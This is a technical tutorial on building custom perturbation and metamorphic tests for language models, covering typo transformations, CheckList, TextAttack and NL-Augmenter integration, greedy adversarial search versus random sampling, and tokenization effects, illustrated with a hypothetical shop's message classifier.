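# Custom perturbation tests for language models: writing them, what libraries cover, and when a failure is real

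## What a perturbation test is and why people write their own

A perturbation test checks how a language model responds to a controlled change in its input. The tester changes a text in a way whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance, runs the model on both versions and compares the answers. Usually the correct answer should stay the same, as when a typo is added to a question. People write these tests because most benchmarks consist of clean text, while real users misspell, drop words and phrase things oddly, so a high benchmark score can overstate how well a model will do in real use. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, made this argument about BERT and similar models, using edits as small as "Prime Monister" for "Prime Minister". Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that typos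 and spacing changes still lowered the accuracy of much newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on public benchmarks.

### The parts of a test

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses a language model to sort customer messages into three classes: refund, delivery or other. Its team has 500 past messages, each labeled by a person. Most customers write on phones, and the team wants to know whether phone-keyboard typos cause the model to misclassify messages.

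One of the 500 messages, the source input, reads "where is my parcel, it was due tuesday" and has the label "delivery". A transformation, which is a function that takes text and returns changed text, replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The result, "where is my parcek, it was due tuesday", is the perturbed input. Before running the test, the team states how it expects the model's two answers to relate, and here they should be identical. The model then classifies both texts. The item passes if the model answers "delivery" both times and fails if it answers "delivery" and then "other".

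The instructions around the message stay the same in both runs. If the shop's team changed the instructions and the message at once, it could not tell which change had mattered. For this reason, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, separate two kinds of change, both of which deserve testing. User-input perturbations change only what an end user could alter, such as the spelling of a query, while prompt-template perturbations change what the developers wrote, such as the order of the instructions.

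The labels let you distinguish more outcomes than pass and fail. An item is a flip if its answer goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the typo. An answer may also change from one wrong class to another, which breaks the expected relation but doesn't change accuracy. If the model wrongly classifies the parcel message as refund both times, the item passes because the two answers agree.

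### CheckList's three test types

Testers can also check for something other than an unchanged answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three types of test in CheckList, a method and software tool that applies software engineering practices to natural language processing (NLP). Many of the paper's examples come from sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

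A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples for one specific skill, with no perturbation. For example, "The food is not poor" should be classified as positive or neutral, but Google's commercial service failed on 54.2% of such sentences. An invariance test changes the text in a way that should not affect the answer. Replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet to an airline should not alter the sentiment, but swaps of this kind changed the Google service's prediction in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test, the tester predicts which way the answer may move. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed a margin of 0.1 on the score, and the same service still failed 34.6% of these cases. They ran the tests in November 2019, so the rates are only of historical interest.

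They also wanted to know whether the method would help people who had never used it. They recruited 18 participants, eight from industry and ten from academia, all with at least intermediate experience in NLP, and gave each two hours to test a BERT model that judged whether two questions from Quora were duplicates. They split the participants into three equal groups. The first had no help. The second received short descriptions of language capabilities worth testing, such as negation or the order of events. The third received the same descriptions and tools that generate examples from templates.

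| Average per participant | No help | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. The templates multiplied the number of examples about fortyfold but added less than one bug on average, and groups of six are too small to read much into that difference. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though a rater who had written none of the tests arrived at nearly the same totals. A larger limitation is that all three groups wrote only minimum functionality tests because time was short, so the study did not measure what invariance tests add. It is still fair evidence that people find more failures when they have a list of things to look for.

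### Testing without labels

Unlike minimum functionality tests, which need a correct answer for every example, invariance and directional tests need none because they check only how two answers relate. Ribeiro and colleagues took this idea from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for software in general. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates it with squaring. A tester may not know the square of a long number, but the number and its negative must have the same square, so a program that returns different results for them has a bug.

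The rule behind such a test is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. Let f be the program under test and x₁, …, xₙ its inputs, at least two of them. A metamorphic relation is an implication from an input relation Rᵢ to an output relation Rₒ:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

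Whenever two inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs should satisfy the output relation Rₒ. In the shop's case, Rᵢ is "x₂ is x₁ with a phone typo that leaves the request clear", and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). An item fails when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. The test doesn't use the message's correct class, so the team could run it on 50,000 unlabelled messages as well as its 500 labelled ones.

Cho and colleagues found an error in GPT-4 this way on a task that involved deciding whether one sentence followed from another. The model answered "neutral" to the original wording and "entailment" (it does follow) to a paraphrase. We can tell that at least one of those answers was wrong without knowing the correct label.

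Without labels, the test does not show which of the two answers is wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake twice passes. Where labels existed, Cho and colleagues found that checking against them exposed more faults than the metamorphic relations did, although the relations also caught some that the labels missed. A test can also report a fault where there is none. If a typo or a paraphrase changes the meaning, Rᵢ, the left side of the implication, is false, and a different answer is no evidence against the model. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models and saw an average failure rate of 18%, but when they checked 937 of the reported failures by hand, only around 60% were real faults. Terragni attributes this largely to the ambiguity of language, because an edit can accidentally change the meaning, and two free-text answers can differ while both are acceptable. The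 shop's model returns one of three class names, so it has only the first of these problems.

### What a standard suite leaves open

A robustness suite comes with ready-made versions of all these parts. Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues built at Meta, takes public benchmarks with known answers, such as the exam questions of MMLU, and applies a fixed set of perturbations: word changes, added context such as a persona, padding with special characters, and paraphrases. It then runs the models and computes the scores. Users can also compare their results with published ones. A team that writes its own test loses that comparison, so it needs a reason to write one. Tran (2026) observes in *perturber* that each study reimplements the perturbations it needs, and that small differences between the versions make robustness numbers hard to compare across studies.

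One reason people write their own tests is vocabulary. Terragni notes that established benchmarks rarely match the setting in which a company uses its model. Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow built their own test set from IT support problems for much the same reason. One entry reads "BitLocker recovery prompt after Group Policy update". A general synonym list has no synonym for "BitLocker", and swapping "policy" for "rule" would break the name of a Windows feature, Group Policy. Even this set is some distance from real use, since GPT-4.1 generated its 420 problems, and the shop would learn nothing about parcels from it.

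People also write their own tests to cover languages other than English. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, found that earlier work was mostly confined to English, and wrote a typo generator for twelve languages. Translating the test items is not enough, because keyboard layouts differ. A plausible slip in English may be implausible in German if the letters involved are not next to each other on a German keyboard. Their generator assumes ten-finger typing, so it swaps two adjacent letters in a word only if different hands would type them. This is a reasonable model of typing at a desk, but a doubtful one of typing on a phone with two thumbs.

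The kinds of errors in a text also depend on how it was produced. Dictation produces no typos. Its errors are whole words that the software misheard, and, as *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) points out, they stay in the message unless the speaker notices and corrects them. The usual measure, word error rate, is the share of words that come out wrong, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. In an eleven-sentence dictation, an error rate of 9% could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one sentence missing from an otherwise perfect text. A transformation for dictated text would have to imitate both. Customer service handles transcribed speech every day. *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026) draws on calls at 11 companies, where the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 14.26% for English and half of the utterances had ten tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer. In an utterance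 that short, a single misheard word may be enough to lose the request.

The last reason people write their own tests is that something has already gone wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues visited the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment service, which already had a routine for this. When customers or staff discovered a bug, the team fixed it and then added new examples to its benchmarks. A transformation extends that routine by turning one complaint into a test on hundreds of messages. In a session of about five hours, the team thought up roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and discovered many unknown bugs in a service it already tested heavily. Some of the ideas were new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou"). Ribeiro and colleagues helped write the tests, so the session is better evidence of what a team that knows its product can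 think of than of how much work it would be to do alone.

### Accidents and attacks

All of these reasons concern people who mean no harm. Changes that an opponent chooses to make the model fail call for a different test. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) calls resilience to unintentional variation "general robustness" and resilience to malicious changes "adversarial robustness". The European Commission's summary of *Article 15*, which covers requirements for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, similarly separates resilience to errors and faults from protection against cyber-attacks, and groups adversarial examples with the attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which don't help classify a customer's accidental typos.

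Testers often call a family of similar transformations, such as typos or paraphrases, an "attack class". The term can mislead, because it doesn't imply a hostile user.

Tests for accidents and tests for attacks differ in how the tester picks the edits. A tester studying accidents draws edits at random from the kinds of mistakes users make and reports how often the answer changes, while one studying attacks searches for an edit that changes it. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes such attacks as selecting small edits that optimise some objective computed from the model. Moradi and Samwald say that most of the methods need access to the model's internals and find worst cases that seldom occur in ordinary use.

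The two results can differ so much that neither can substitute for the other. Suppose a message has 40 letters and each letter has four neighbours on the keyboard, which makes 160 possible single-key typos. If three of them cause the model to choose the wrong class, a random typo causes an error about 2% of the time, while an attacker who can try all 160 succeeds every time.

What counts as robustness testing is partly a matter of judgement. Tran includes natural changes that a real user could make and that keep the meaning, but rules out hidden instructions. Under this rule, look-alike characters from other alphabets are in scope, even though forgers also use them, because the text still reads the same and carries no added instruction. The shop's team could reasonably leave them out, since customers will hardly ever type one.

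The company wants to know how accidental typos affect the model, so it will randomly sample typos that people make on phones, add them to the 500 messages and leave the instructions unchanged. If it comes to suspect that some customers word their messages to get into the refund queue, it will need a second test that searches for wordings that get a message sent there.

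## Writing a custom transformation

The shop's team has decided to put random phone typos into its 500 messages, so it needs a function to add them. Changing a letter takes a line or two of code. It is harder to decide which words the function may change and what it should do when it finds nothing to change, and a mistake in either decision produces failures that the model didn't cause.

### Stating what must happen to the answer

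The team first writes down how the model's answers to the original and edited messages should relate, because this determines which edits are acceptable. Here the class should stay the same, so a wrong digit in an order number does little harm. If the team later tests a model that looks up orders, both messages should lead to the same order, and a wrong digit would make the test invalid.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool in which each metamorphic relation has a function that changes the input and a function that compares the two outputs. A relation can also include checks that a pair must pass before it counts. One relation adds random spaces to the input, which should not change the answer. In one example, the input gave "cirque" as the name for the area where a glacier forms, followed by the question of which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered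 "unknown", because the text doesn't name anything that glaciers produce. With the extra spaces, it answered "cirque".

### Choosing which words may change

The function should edit only text that the customer typed, not the instructions to the model or anything the customer pasted into the message, such as a shipping notice from the shop. Some tasks have more than one input text. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, for example, Cho and colleagues change either sentence or both, so one source input can produce several perturbed inputs.

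Some of the customer's own words also need protection. A good rule is to protect anything that affects the answer and that a reader couldn't restore. A reader can tell that "parcek" should be "parcel", but not that order 48213 should have been order 48123. The same goes for formulas, where one wrong character gives a different formula that looks just as plausible.

Negations need protection because they are short and reverse the meaning. TextAttack is a Python library for changing texts and attacking language models. Its project page shows how several of its transformations change the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" without this protection. Deleting random letters turns "not" into "nt", which is still readable. Replacing words with supposed synonyms turns "cannot" into "significant", which removes the negation.

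In multiple-choice tests, the answer options need to stay unchanged too. Tran changed only the question in items from ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, and kept the options and the correct answer byte-for-byte identical. If the model then ranked a different option highest, a change in the options could not be the reason. Tran's transformation that drops common words also keeps question words, negations and logic words.

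The shop's team protects order numbers, amounts and negations. Only the negations matter much for sorting messages into three classes, but the team wants to reuse the function on the model that looks up orders. The team leaves words such as "refund" and "parcel" unprotected, even though they largely determine the class, because customers do misspell them and a reader can still recognise "refubd". Protecting these words would remove the cases the team most wants to learn about.

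### The function

The code below makes each typo by calling a separate function, `slip(word, rng)`, which takes a word and a random number generator and returns the word with one letter changed.

```python
import random, re

PROTECTED = re.compile(
    r"\d|\b(no|not|never|none|nothing|without|cannot)\b"
    r"|\b(do|does|did|is|was|are|were|has|have|had|ca|wo|could|would)n['’]?t\b", re.I)

def editable(word):
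    return any(c.isalpha() for c in word) and not PROTECTED.search(word)

def phone_typos(text, intensity=0.1, seed=0):
    parts = re.split(r"(\s+)", text)              # words and the spaces between them
    spots = [i for i, part in enumerate(parts) if editable(part)]
    if not spots:
        return None                               # nothing to change
    rng = random.Random(f"{seed}|{text}")
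    for i in rng.sample(spots, max(1, round(intensity * len(spots)))):
        parts[i] = slip(parts[i], rng)
    changed = "".join(parts)
    return changed if changed != text else None
```

The pattern `PROTECTED` matches any digit and a list of negations. Since `editable` checks everything between two spaces, a single digit protects the whole of "£35" or "GB-48213". The pattern also covers contractions without an apostrophe, such as "didnt", because people often leave it out on a phone. It still misses amounts written as words ("twenty pounds"), and if a customer writes "GB 48213" with a space, "GB" is no longer protected. The easiest way to find such gaps is to run the function on real messages and read 50 of the results.

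The parameter `intensity` sets the share of editable words that get a typo. At 0.1, "where is my parcel, it was due tuesday" has eight editable words and gets one typo, while a message with 20 gets two. The function always changes at least one word if it can, so "refund please" gets a typo in half of its words. Because very short messages can get a larger share of typos than the setting, the team should record how many words changed in each message.

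The seed, a starting value for a random number generator, makes the typos repeatable because the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. The function combines the seed with the text of the message, so each message gets its own typos, and they stay the same if someone reorders the dataset or adds more messages. Tran designed *perturber* with a similar aim. Every call takes a seed, zero by default, and the program resets its random generators before each edit.

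QSTN, a Python library with tools for changing prompts, includes a typo function that gives each letter a 10% chance of replacement by default. The function has no seed argument and uses Python's shared random generator. A tester can seed that generator beforehand, but any other code that draws a random number in between will alter the typos. The number of typos also varies by chance, so a ten-letter message stays unchanged about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

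An unchanged message should not count as a test. Suppose the function can edit only 400 of the 500 messages, and the model fails on 40 of those 400. The failure rate is 10%, but it appears to be 8% if the other 100 messages count as passes. So `phone_typos` returns `None`, Python's empty value, when it has changed nothing. Custom functions for text_sensitivity, another Python library for testing text models, should do the same. The team should still report how many messages it skipped, because the skipped messages may differ from the rest. For example, the results would leave out every message that consists only of an order number.

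### Testing the function itself

A faulty transformation can produce wrong text without raising an error. For example, TextAttack can use a language model to suggest replacements for a word, and its *Releases* page records a bug that made it pick the least likely suggestions first. The maintainers later also had to fix the library's built-in keyboard-typo transformation.

Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a piece of code, catch many of these faults before the team spends money on running the model. Four are enough to start with:

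```python
def protected(text):
    return [m.group() for m in PROTECTED.finditer(text)]

def test_phone_typos():
    text = "order 48213 has not arrived and i paid £35"
    result = phone_typos(text, seed=1)
    assert result is not None and result != text           # it makes a change
    assert result == phone_typos(text, seed=1)             # same seed, same typos
    assert protected(result) == protected(text)            # numbers and negations survive
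    assert phone_typos("48213") is None and phone_typos("") is None
```

The check on protected words is worth running on all 500 messages, because a typo can also create a negation. The letters h and n are neighbours on the keyboard, so "the charger gets hot" can become "the charger gets not". The typo adds a protected word, so the lists from before and after the change differ, the check fails, and the team can discard that typo.

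Tran ran similar checks on the 63 transformations in *perturber* that don't use a language model. All of them produced identical output in 20 repeats with each of five seeds, and all handled empty text correctly. Tran also checked whether transformations listed as depending on the seed gave different results for different seeds. This check would be useful for the shop too, because a function that accidentally ignored its seed would pass all four tests above.

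### Adding it to CheckList and NL-Augmenter

The team could now write its own loop to run the model and compare the answers. An existing library saves some of that work, but how much code the team still has to write depends on the library.

CheckList needs the least. Its helper `Perturb.perturb` takes a list of texts and any function that changes a text:

```python
from checklist.perturb import Perturb
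from checklist.test_types import INV

pairs = Perturb.perturb(messages, phone_typos, intensity=0.2)
test = INV(**pairs)
```

The result pairs each message with its changed version, and `INV` turns these pairs into an invariance test. In the *CheckList* documentation, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) give an example function that replaces the name John with Luke and Mark. It returns `None` for "Mary is a woman", and CheckList leaves that sentence out of the test. `phone_typos` already follows this convention. A tester who expects something other than an unchanged answer can supply a second function that compares the predictions and returns true for a pass, false for a failure and `None` for a pair that should not count.

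CheckList can call a model directly, or it can write the texts to a file and read the predictions from another file. Using files suits the shop, whose model runs on another company's servers, because the team can collect the predictions once and rescore them later without paying again.

NL-Augmenter is a library of transformations that many researchers have contributed, so it asks for more structure. GEM, a benchmark project for text generation, publishes a tutorial on adding one. The contributor copies the folder of an existing transformation, such as the one for keyboard typos, and rewrites the class inside it. For a transformation that takes one text and returns changed versions of it, the class builds on `SentenceOperation`:

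```python
class PhoneTypos(SentenceOperation):              # imports as in the copied file
    tasks = [TaskType.TEXT_CLASSIFICATION]
    languages = ["en"]

    def __init__(self, seed=0, max_outputs=1, intensity=0.1):
        super().__init__(seed, max_outputs=max_outputs)
        self.intensity = intensity

    def generate(self, sentence):
        texts = [phone_typos(sentence, self.intensity, self.seed + i)
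                 for i in range(self.max_outputs)]
        return [t for t in texts if t is not None]
```

The class lists the tasks and languages it suits. A list of keywords, omitted here, describes the kind of change. `generate` returns a list, which is empty if nothing could change. Adding `i` to the seed gives each output a different set of typos. The sample class in GEM's tutorial doesn't do this. It inserts a fixed phrase after every second word, so a user who asks for three outputs gets three identical texts.

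The contributor then writes at least five test cases in `test.json`, each with an input and its exact expected output, and runs them with the testing tool pytest. The tests can require exact outputs only because the seed is fixed. To add the transformation to the public library, the contributor also describes its purpose and limitations and submits both the transformation and the description for review. The shop can skip the submission and use its own copy, which also keeps customers' messages out of a public test file.

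### TextAttack's four parts

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) built the *TextAttack* library to make it easier to compare attacks, which are methods for finding edits that make a language model fail. Researchers had published many attacks, but each had its own code, which made them hard to compare. The library divides every attack into four parts. Its first version rebuilt 16 published attacks this way, often with only one or two new parts for each.

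| Part | What it does | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Takes a text and returns a list of changed texts | Proposes typos for each word |
| Constraints | Accept or reject each changed text | Reject a second change to the same word |
| Goal function | Scores the model's answer and decides whether the attack has succeeded | Succeeds when the class is no longer the correct one |
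| Search method | Chooses which changes to try and which to keep | Starts with the words that matter most to the model |

Testers can replace each part separately. If the shop suspects that customers word their messages to get into the refund queue, it can keep the search method and change the goal function so that only the answer "refund" counts as a success. It would also need a transformation that rewords messages, since these customers are unlikely to rely on typos.

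To add its typos, the team writes a subclass of `WordSwap`, which means a class that inherits the code for splitting a text into words and putting it back together. As TextAttack's tutorial shows, only one method is left to write:

```python
from textattack.transformations import WordSwap

class PhoneTypo(WordSwap):
    def _get_replacement_words(self, word):
        if not editable(word):
            return []
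        rng = random.Random(word)
        return [slip(word, rng) for _ in range(3)]
```

The method takes one word and returns a list of possible replacements, here three typos. It does not choose which words to change, so it has no `intensity` parameter. The word itself seeds the generator, so the same word always gets the same three typos.

The method receives only one word, so it can't check whether "GB" belongs to the number after it. A transformation that needs the surrounding words must instead override `_get_transformations`, which receives the whole text and the positions that may change. TextAttack's *Word Swap Transformation by swapping the order of words* is a short example to copy. It swaps two words at random positions and sets a property that marks the transformation as random.

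The current release of TextAttack, 0.3.11, came out in August 2026. The project page still describes the library as "alpha", so the team should note the version alongside its results.

### A greedy search step by step

A search method determines which typos reach the model. Many attacks in TextAttack use a greedy search, which keeps the best change at each step and never reverses it. To save time, it first ranks the words by how much each one affects the model's output.

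Suppose the shop's model outputs a probability for each class and assigns the parcel message a 0.90 probability of being about delivery. A constraint excludes common words such as "is" and "my", leaving "parcel", "due" and "tuesday". The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Change to the message | Probability of "delivery" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.90 |
| Rank the words | Remove "parcel" | 0.55 |
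| | Remove "due" | 0.72 |
| | Remove "tuesday" | 0.81 |
| Replace "parcel" | "psrcel" | 0.74 |
| | "patcel" | 0.70 |
| | "parcek" | 0.63 |
| Keep "parcek", replace "due" | "dur" | 0.57 |
| | "fue" | 0.55 |
| | "dye" | 0.31 |

Removing "parcel" lowers the probability of "delivery" most, so the search starts with that word. None of the three typos it tries there changes the class, so it keeps "parcek", which lowers the probability most. It then moves on to "due". With "dye", the probability of "delivery" falls to 0.31, below that of "other", and the search stops. The result is "where is my parcek, it was dye tuesday". The search ran the model ten times and did not have to change "tuesday".

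TextAttack can measure a word's importance by removing it, replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word, or calculating its influence from the model's gradients, which requires access to the model itself. Removal and replacement both depend on the model's output probabilities. If the model returns only a class name, as the shop's does, removing a word usually doesn't change the output, so all the words appear equally unimportant. The team would have to get probabilities from its provider or accept a search that tries words in an arbitrary order.

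The ranking greatly reduces the number of model runs the search needs. With n editable words and c candidate replacements for each, a ranked search runs the model at most 1 + n + nc times. A greedy search without the ranking tries every candidate for every remaining word at each step, which can take up to 1 + cn(n + 1)/2 runs. For 40 words and one candidate each, the maximum is 81 runs with the ranking and 821 without it.

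The example run in TextAttack's tutorial uses the unranked version. It replaces words with "banana" and targets a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. The search changed the model's answer on eight of ten articles, which averaged 63 words, and needed an average of 934 model runs per article. In one report about card fraud, replacing the single word "card" was enough. In the two articles where the search failed, the model still chose the science and technology class after the search had replaced most of the content words.

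The run shows how the parts fit together, but the success rate is weak evidence about the model. Without a constraint on meaning, the search can replace the words that identify the article's topic, and few readers could recognize a business story after "pension", "unions" and "workers" have all become "banana". Even with such constraints, searches often find edits that change the correct answer.

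### Searching and sampling

The shop's first test doesn't need a search because it applies `phone_typos` once to each message, whatever the effect on the model. TextAttack also supports this through its `Augmenter` class, which uses a transformation and constraints but no goal function or search method. The user sets the share of words to change and the number of versions per text.

The difference between the two approaches can be stated exactly. For message i, let pᵢ be the share of all possible typos that make the model choose the wrong class. With N messages that the model classifies correctly to begin with:

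typical failure rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

worst-case failure rate = (number of messages with pᵢ > 0) / N

Adding one random typo to each message estimates the typical failure rate. A perfect search would find the worst-case rate, because it would find a harmful typo for every message that has one.

Suppose the model classifies all 500 messages correctly. In each of 200 messages, three of the 160 possible typos are harmful, and in the other 300, none are. The typical rate is (200/500) × (3/160) = 0.75%, so a test with one random typo per message would find about four failures. The worst-case rate is 40%, or 200 failures.

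Some tests fall between the two. A team might try ten random typos on each message and count a failure if any of them changes the class. Each of the 200 vulnerable messages would then fail with a probability of 1 − (157/160)¹⁰, or about 17%, and the overall rate would be about 7%. This rate rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the team also reports that number.

A greedy search can also miss the worst case because it doesn't try every combination of edits. Changing the two most important words may have no effect, even when changing the first and third most important would have worked. A harmful edit may therefore exist even if the search finds none. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since the 40-letter message with 160 possible single typos has 12,480 combinations of two.

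TextAttack's ranked search has a setting that puts the words in random order. Even with this setting, which is easy to mistake for random sampling, the search compares the candidates for each word and keeps the most damaging one. The result is therefore a less efficient estimate of the worst case and doesn't measure the effect of typical typos.

Sampling also takes fewer model runs than searching. The shop needs 1,000 runs, one for each original message and one for each changed version. At the tutorial's rate, a search over 500 messages would take 467,000 runs, although the shop's messages are shorter and a ranked search would need far fewer.

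### Combining transformations

Real messages often contain several kinds of noise at once, such as a mistyped letter and a missing space. A tester can imitate this by passing the output of one transformation to the next, but the order affects the result. Tran gives an example with one transformation that capitalises the first letter of every word and another that removes the space between two words. Capitalising "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld". Merging first gives "helloworld", which is one word, so capitalising it gives "Helloworld".

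For the shop, the order of the transformations also affects which words are protected. In "has not arrived", the function leaves "not" unchanged. If another transformation has already merged the words into "has notarrived", the pattern no longer finds a separate "not", and a typo can fall on the negation. Adding the typos first avoids this. Merging can also protect an extra word. The function would leave all of "48213has" unchanged because it contains a digit.

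Three transformations can run in six orders and four in 24, so testing every order is rarely worthwhile. It makes more sense to apply them in the order the changes happen in practice. If customers make typos and the shop's web form then removes line breaks, the test should add typos first and remove line breaks second. The team should record the order with the seed and the intensity, because a colleague who reverses it will be running a different test.

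Some transformations can also undo each other. TextAttack's *CheckList* recipe combines five kinds of edit based on CheckList's invariance tests. One shortens phrases such as "is not" to "isn't", and another expands them again. A search free to use both might alternate between them forever, so the recipe includes a constraint against changing the same word twice. The shop could have the same problem if it combined a transformation that drops apostrophes with one that restores them. A simple chain would hide the problem because the message would come out unchanged. Comparing the final text with the original, as `phone_typos` does for its own edits, would catch this.

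## Typo transformations

The function `phone_typos` picks the words to change and calls `slip` to change them. The team still has to write `slip`, and for that it needs to know what kinds of typos exist and which ones its customers make.

### Kinds of typos

Most typo generators use some of these edits:

| Kind | How a program makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | Replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | parcel → parcek |
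| Stray key | Adds a nearby letter, as if the finger had hit two keys | parcel → parcerl |
| Omission | Deletes a letter | parcel → parcl |
| Doubling | Repeats a letter | parcel → parccel |
| Transposition | Swaps two adjacent letters | parcel → parcle |
| Phonetic misspelling | Looks the word up in a list of common misspellings | available → availible |
| Merged words | Deletes a space | my parcel → myparcel |
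| Split word | Inserts a space | parcel → par cel |
| Real-word error | Swaps the word for a similar one | there → their |

Typing slips can happen in any word, so a program can imitate them with only a keyboard layout and a random number generator. A few rules keep the results plausible. For example, Moradi and Samwald delete letters only from words of at least three letters, and they never delete the first or last letter.

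Phonetic misspellings are different because the writer believes the spelling is correct. A program can't easily derive them from the keyboard layout, so it needs a list. Moradi and Samwald use Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, also uses a list. The example "availible" comes from HELM's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*. If a tester sets HELM's misspelling probability to 10%, fewer than 10% of words will change, because most words have no entry in the list.

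HELM replaces each space with a random number of spaces, possibly zero, so it can merge words. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) includes an example sentence with one added space ("demeanor" becomes "demean or") and one missing space ("then and" becomes "thenand"). A spelling checker would accept "demean or" because both halves are words. On a phone, a thumb that misses the space bar often hits a letter just above it, such as b or n ("mybparcel"), and deleting spaces doesn't reproduce this error.

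Real-word errors can come from confusing two words, such as "their" and "there", or from a typing slip that produces another word, such as "die" for "due". Autocorrect can also introduce them when it replaces an unknown string with the wrong dictionary word. A test can generate these errors from a list of word pairs that people confuse.

### The slip function for a phone keyboard

The version of `slip` below covers neighbouring keys, omissions, doublings and transpositions:

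```python
ROWS = [("qwertyuiop", 0), ("asdfghjkl", 0.5), ("zxcvbnm", 1.5)]   # keys, left edge
KEYS = {c: (x + left, y) for y, (row, left) in enumerate(ROWS)
        for x, c in enumerate(row)}
NEAR = {a: [b for b in KEYS if b != a
            and abs(KEYS[a][0] - KEYS[b][0]) <= 1
            and abs(KEYS[a][1] - KEYS[b][1]) <= 1] for a in KEYS}

def slip(word, rng):
    spots = [i for i, c in enumerate(word) if c.lower() in NEAR]
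    if not spots:
        return word                                    # no letter on this keyboard
    i = rng.choice(spots)
    c, before, after = word[i], word[:i], word[i + 1:]
    key = rng.choice(NEAR[c.lower()])
    options = [before + (key.upper() if c.isupper() else key) + after]
    if i != spots[0]:                                  # not the first letter
        options += [before + after, before + c + c + after]
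        if i + 1 in spots and word[i + 1] != c:
            options.append(before + after[0] + c + after[1:])
    return rng.choice(options)
```

`ROWS` gives the letters in each row and the row's indent in key widths. The indents matter because z sits directly below s on a typical phone but between a and s on a desktop keyboard. Two keys count as neighbours if they are at most one key width and one row apart.

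A keyboard map used to generate typos should not list any letter as its own neighbour. If a letter can replace itself, some typos change nothing, and the real intensity is lower than the setting. The Stanford documentation lists this fix among the corrections HELM made to the keyboard map it took from NL-Augmenter.

The first letter of a word can only change to a neighbouring key. Zhao and colleagues similarly place more typos in the middle and at the end of words, because earlier research found more errors there. They also make a word's chance of getting a typo proportional to the square root of its length, so "tuesday" is nearly twice as likely to get one as "is" (√7 ÷ √2 ≈ 1.9), whereas `phone_typos` is equally likely to put a typo in either.

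The kinds of slip are also equally likely wherever they are possible. These equal chances are placeholders that the team should replace with the proportions it counts in its own messages. `slip` processes one word at a time, so merged words need a separate function that works on the whole text.

### Why a typo affects a language model

A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives a number for each token rather than the letters themselves. A common word often has its own token, but the tokenizer splits a rare string into several.

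Suppose a small, invented vocabulary contains "parcel", "par", "ce" and every single letter, and the tokenizer always takes the longest piece that fits:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| parcel | `parcel` |
| parcek | `par` `ce` `k` |

One wrong letter has turned one token into three. The token for "parcel" appeared many times in the training data, often near words about deliveries, but these three pieces rarely or never appeared in this order. The model has to infer the intended word from the pieces and the rest of the message. Real tokenizers split words differently, so the same typo can break up a word for one model and change little for another.

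Tran gives the same explanation for why typos and split words change a model's answers. But a typo changes the letters as well as the tokens, so a failure on "parcek" doesn't show which change caused it. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, separate the two with retokenization, which changes the tokens without changing any characters. For example, they might give the model "probable" as "prob" and "able" even though it has a single token for the word.

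OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, failed programming tasks more often as Jain and colleagues split more of the words in unusual ways, so an unfamiliar split can cause errors on its own. The model still recovered most of the content, though. When a prompt contained an oddly split copy of a passage followed by the normal version, the model predicted the normal version almost perfectly. Its average loss per token fell from about 2.5 nats, a unit of information, to about 0.06.

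Rare tokens can't explain every failure. Tran found that replacing a word with one that people confuse it with could change a model's answer without changing the number of tokens. When "their" replaces "there", both words are common, and the failure comes from the model receiving a different word.

### How many typos to add

Romanou and colleagues generate the typos in Brittlebench with AugLy, an open-source library for altering text and other data. By default, the probability of a typo is 0.5 for each word and 0.5 for each character, so about six words in a 12-word message are selected. If every word has five letters and the character setting applies to every letter in the selected words, about 15 of the message's 60 letters change.

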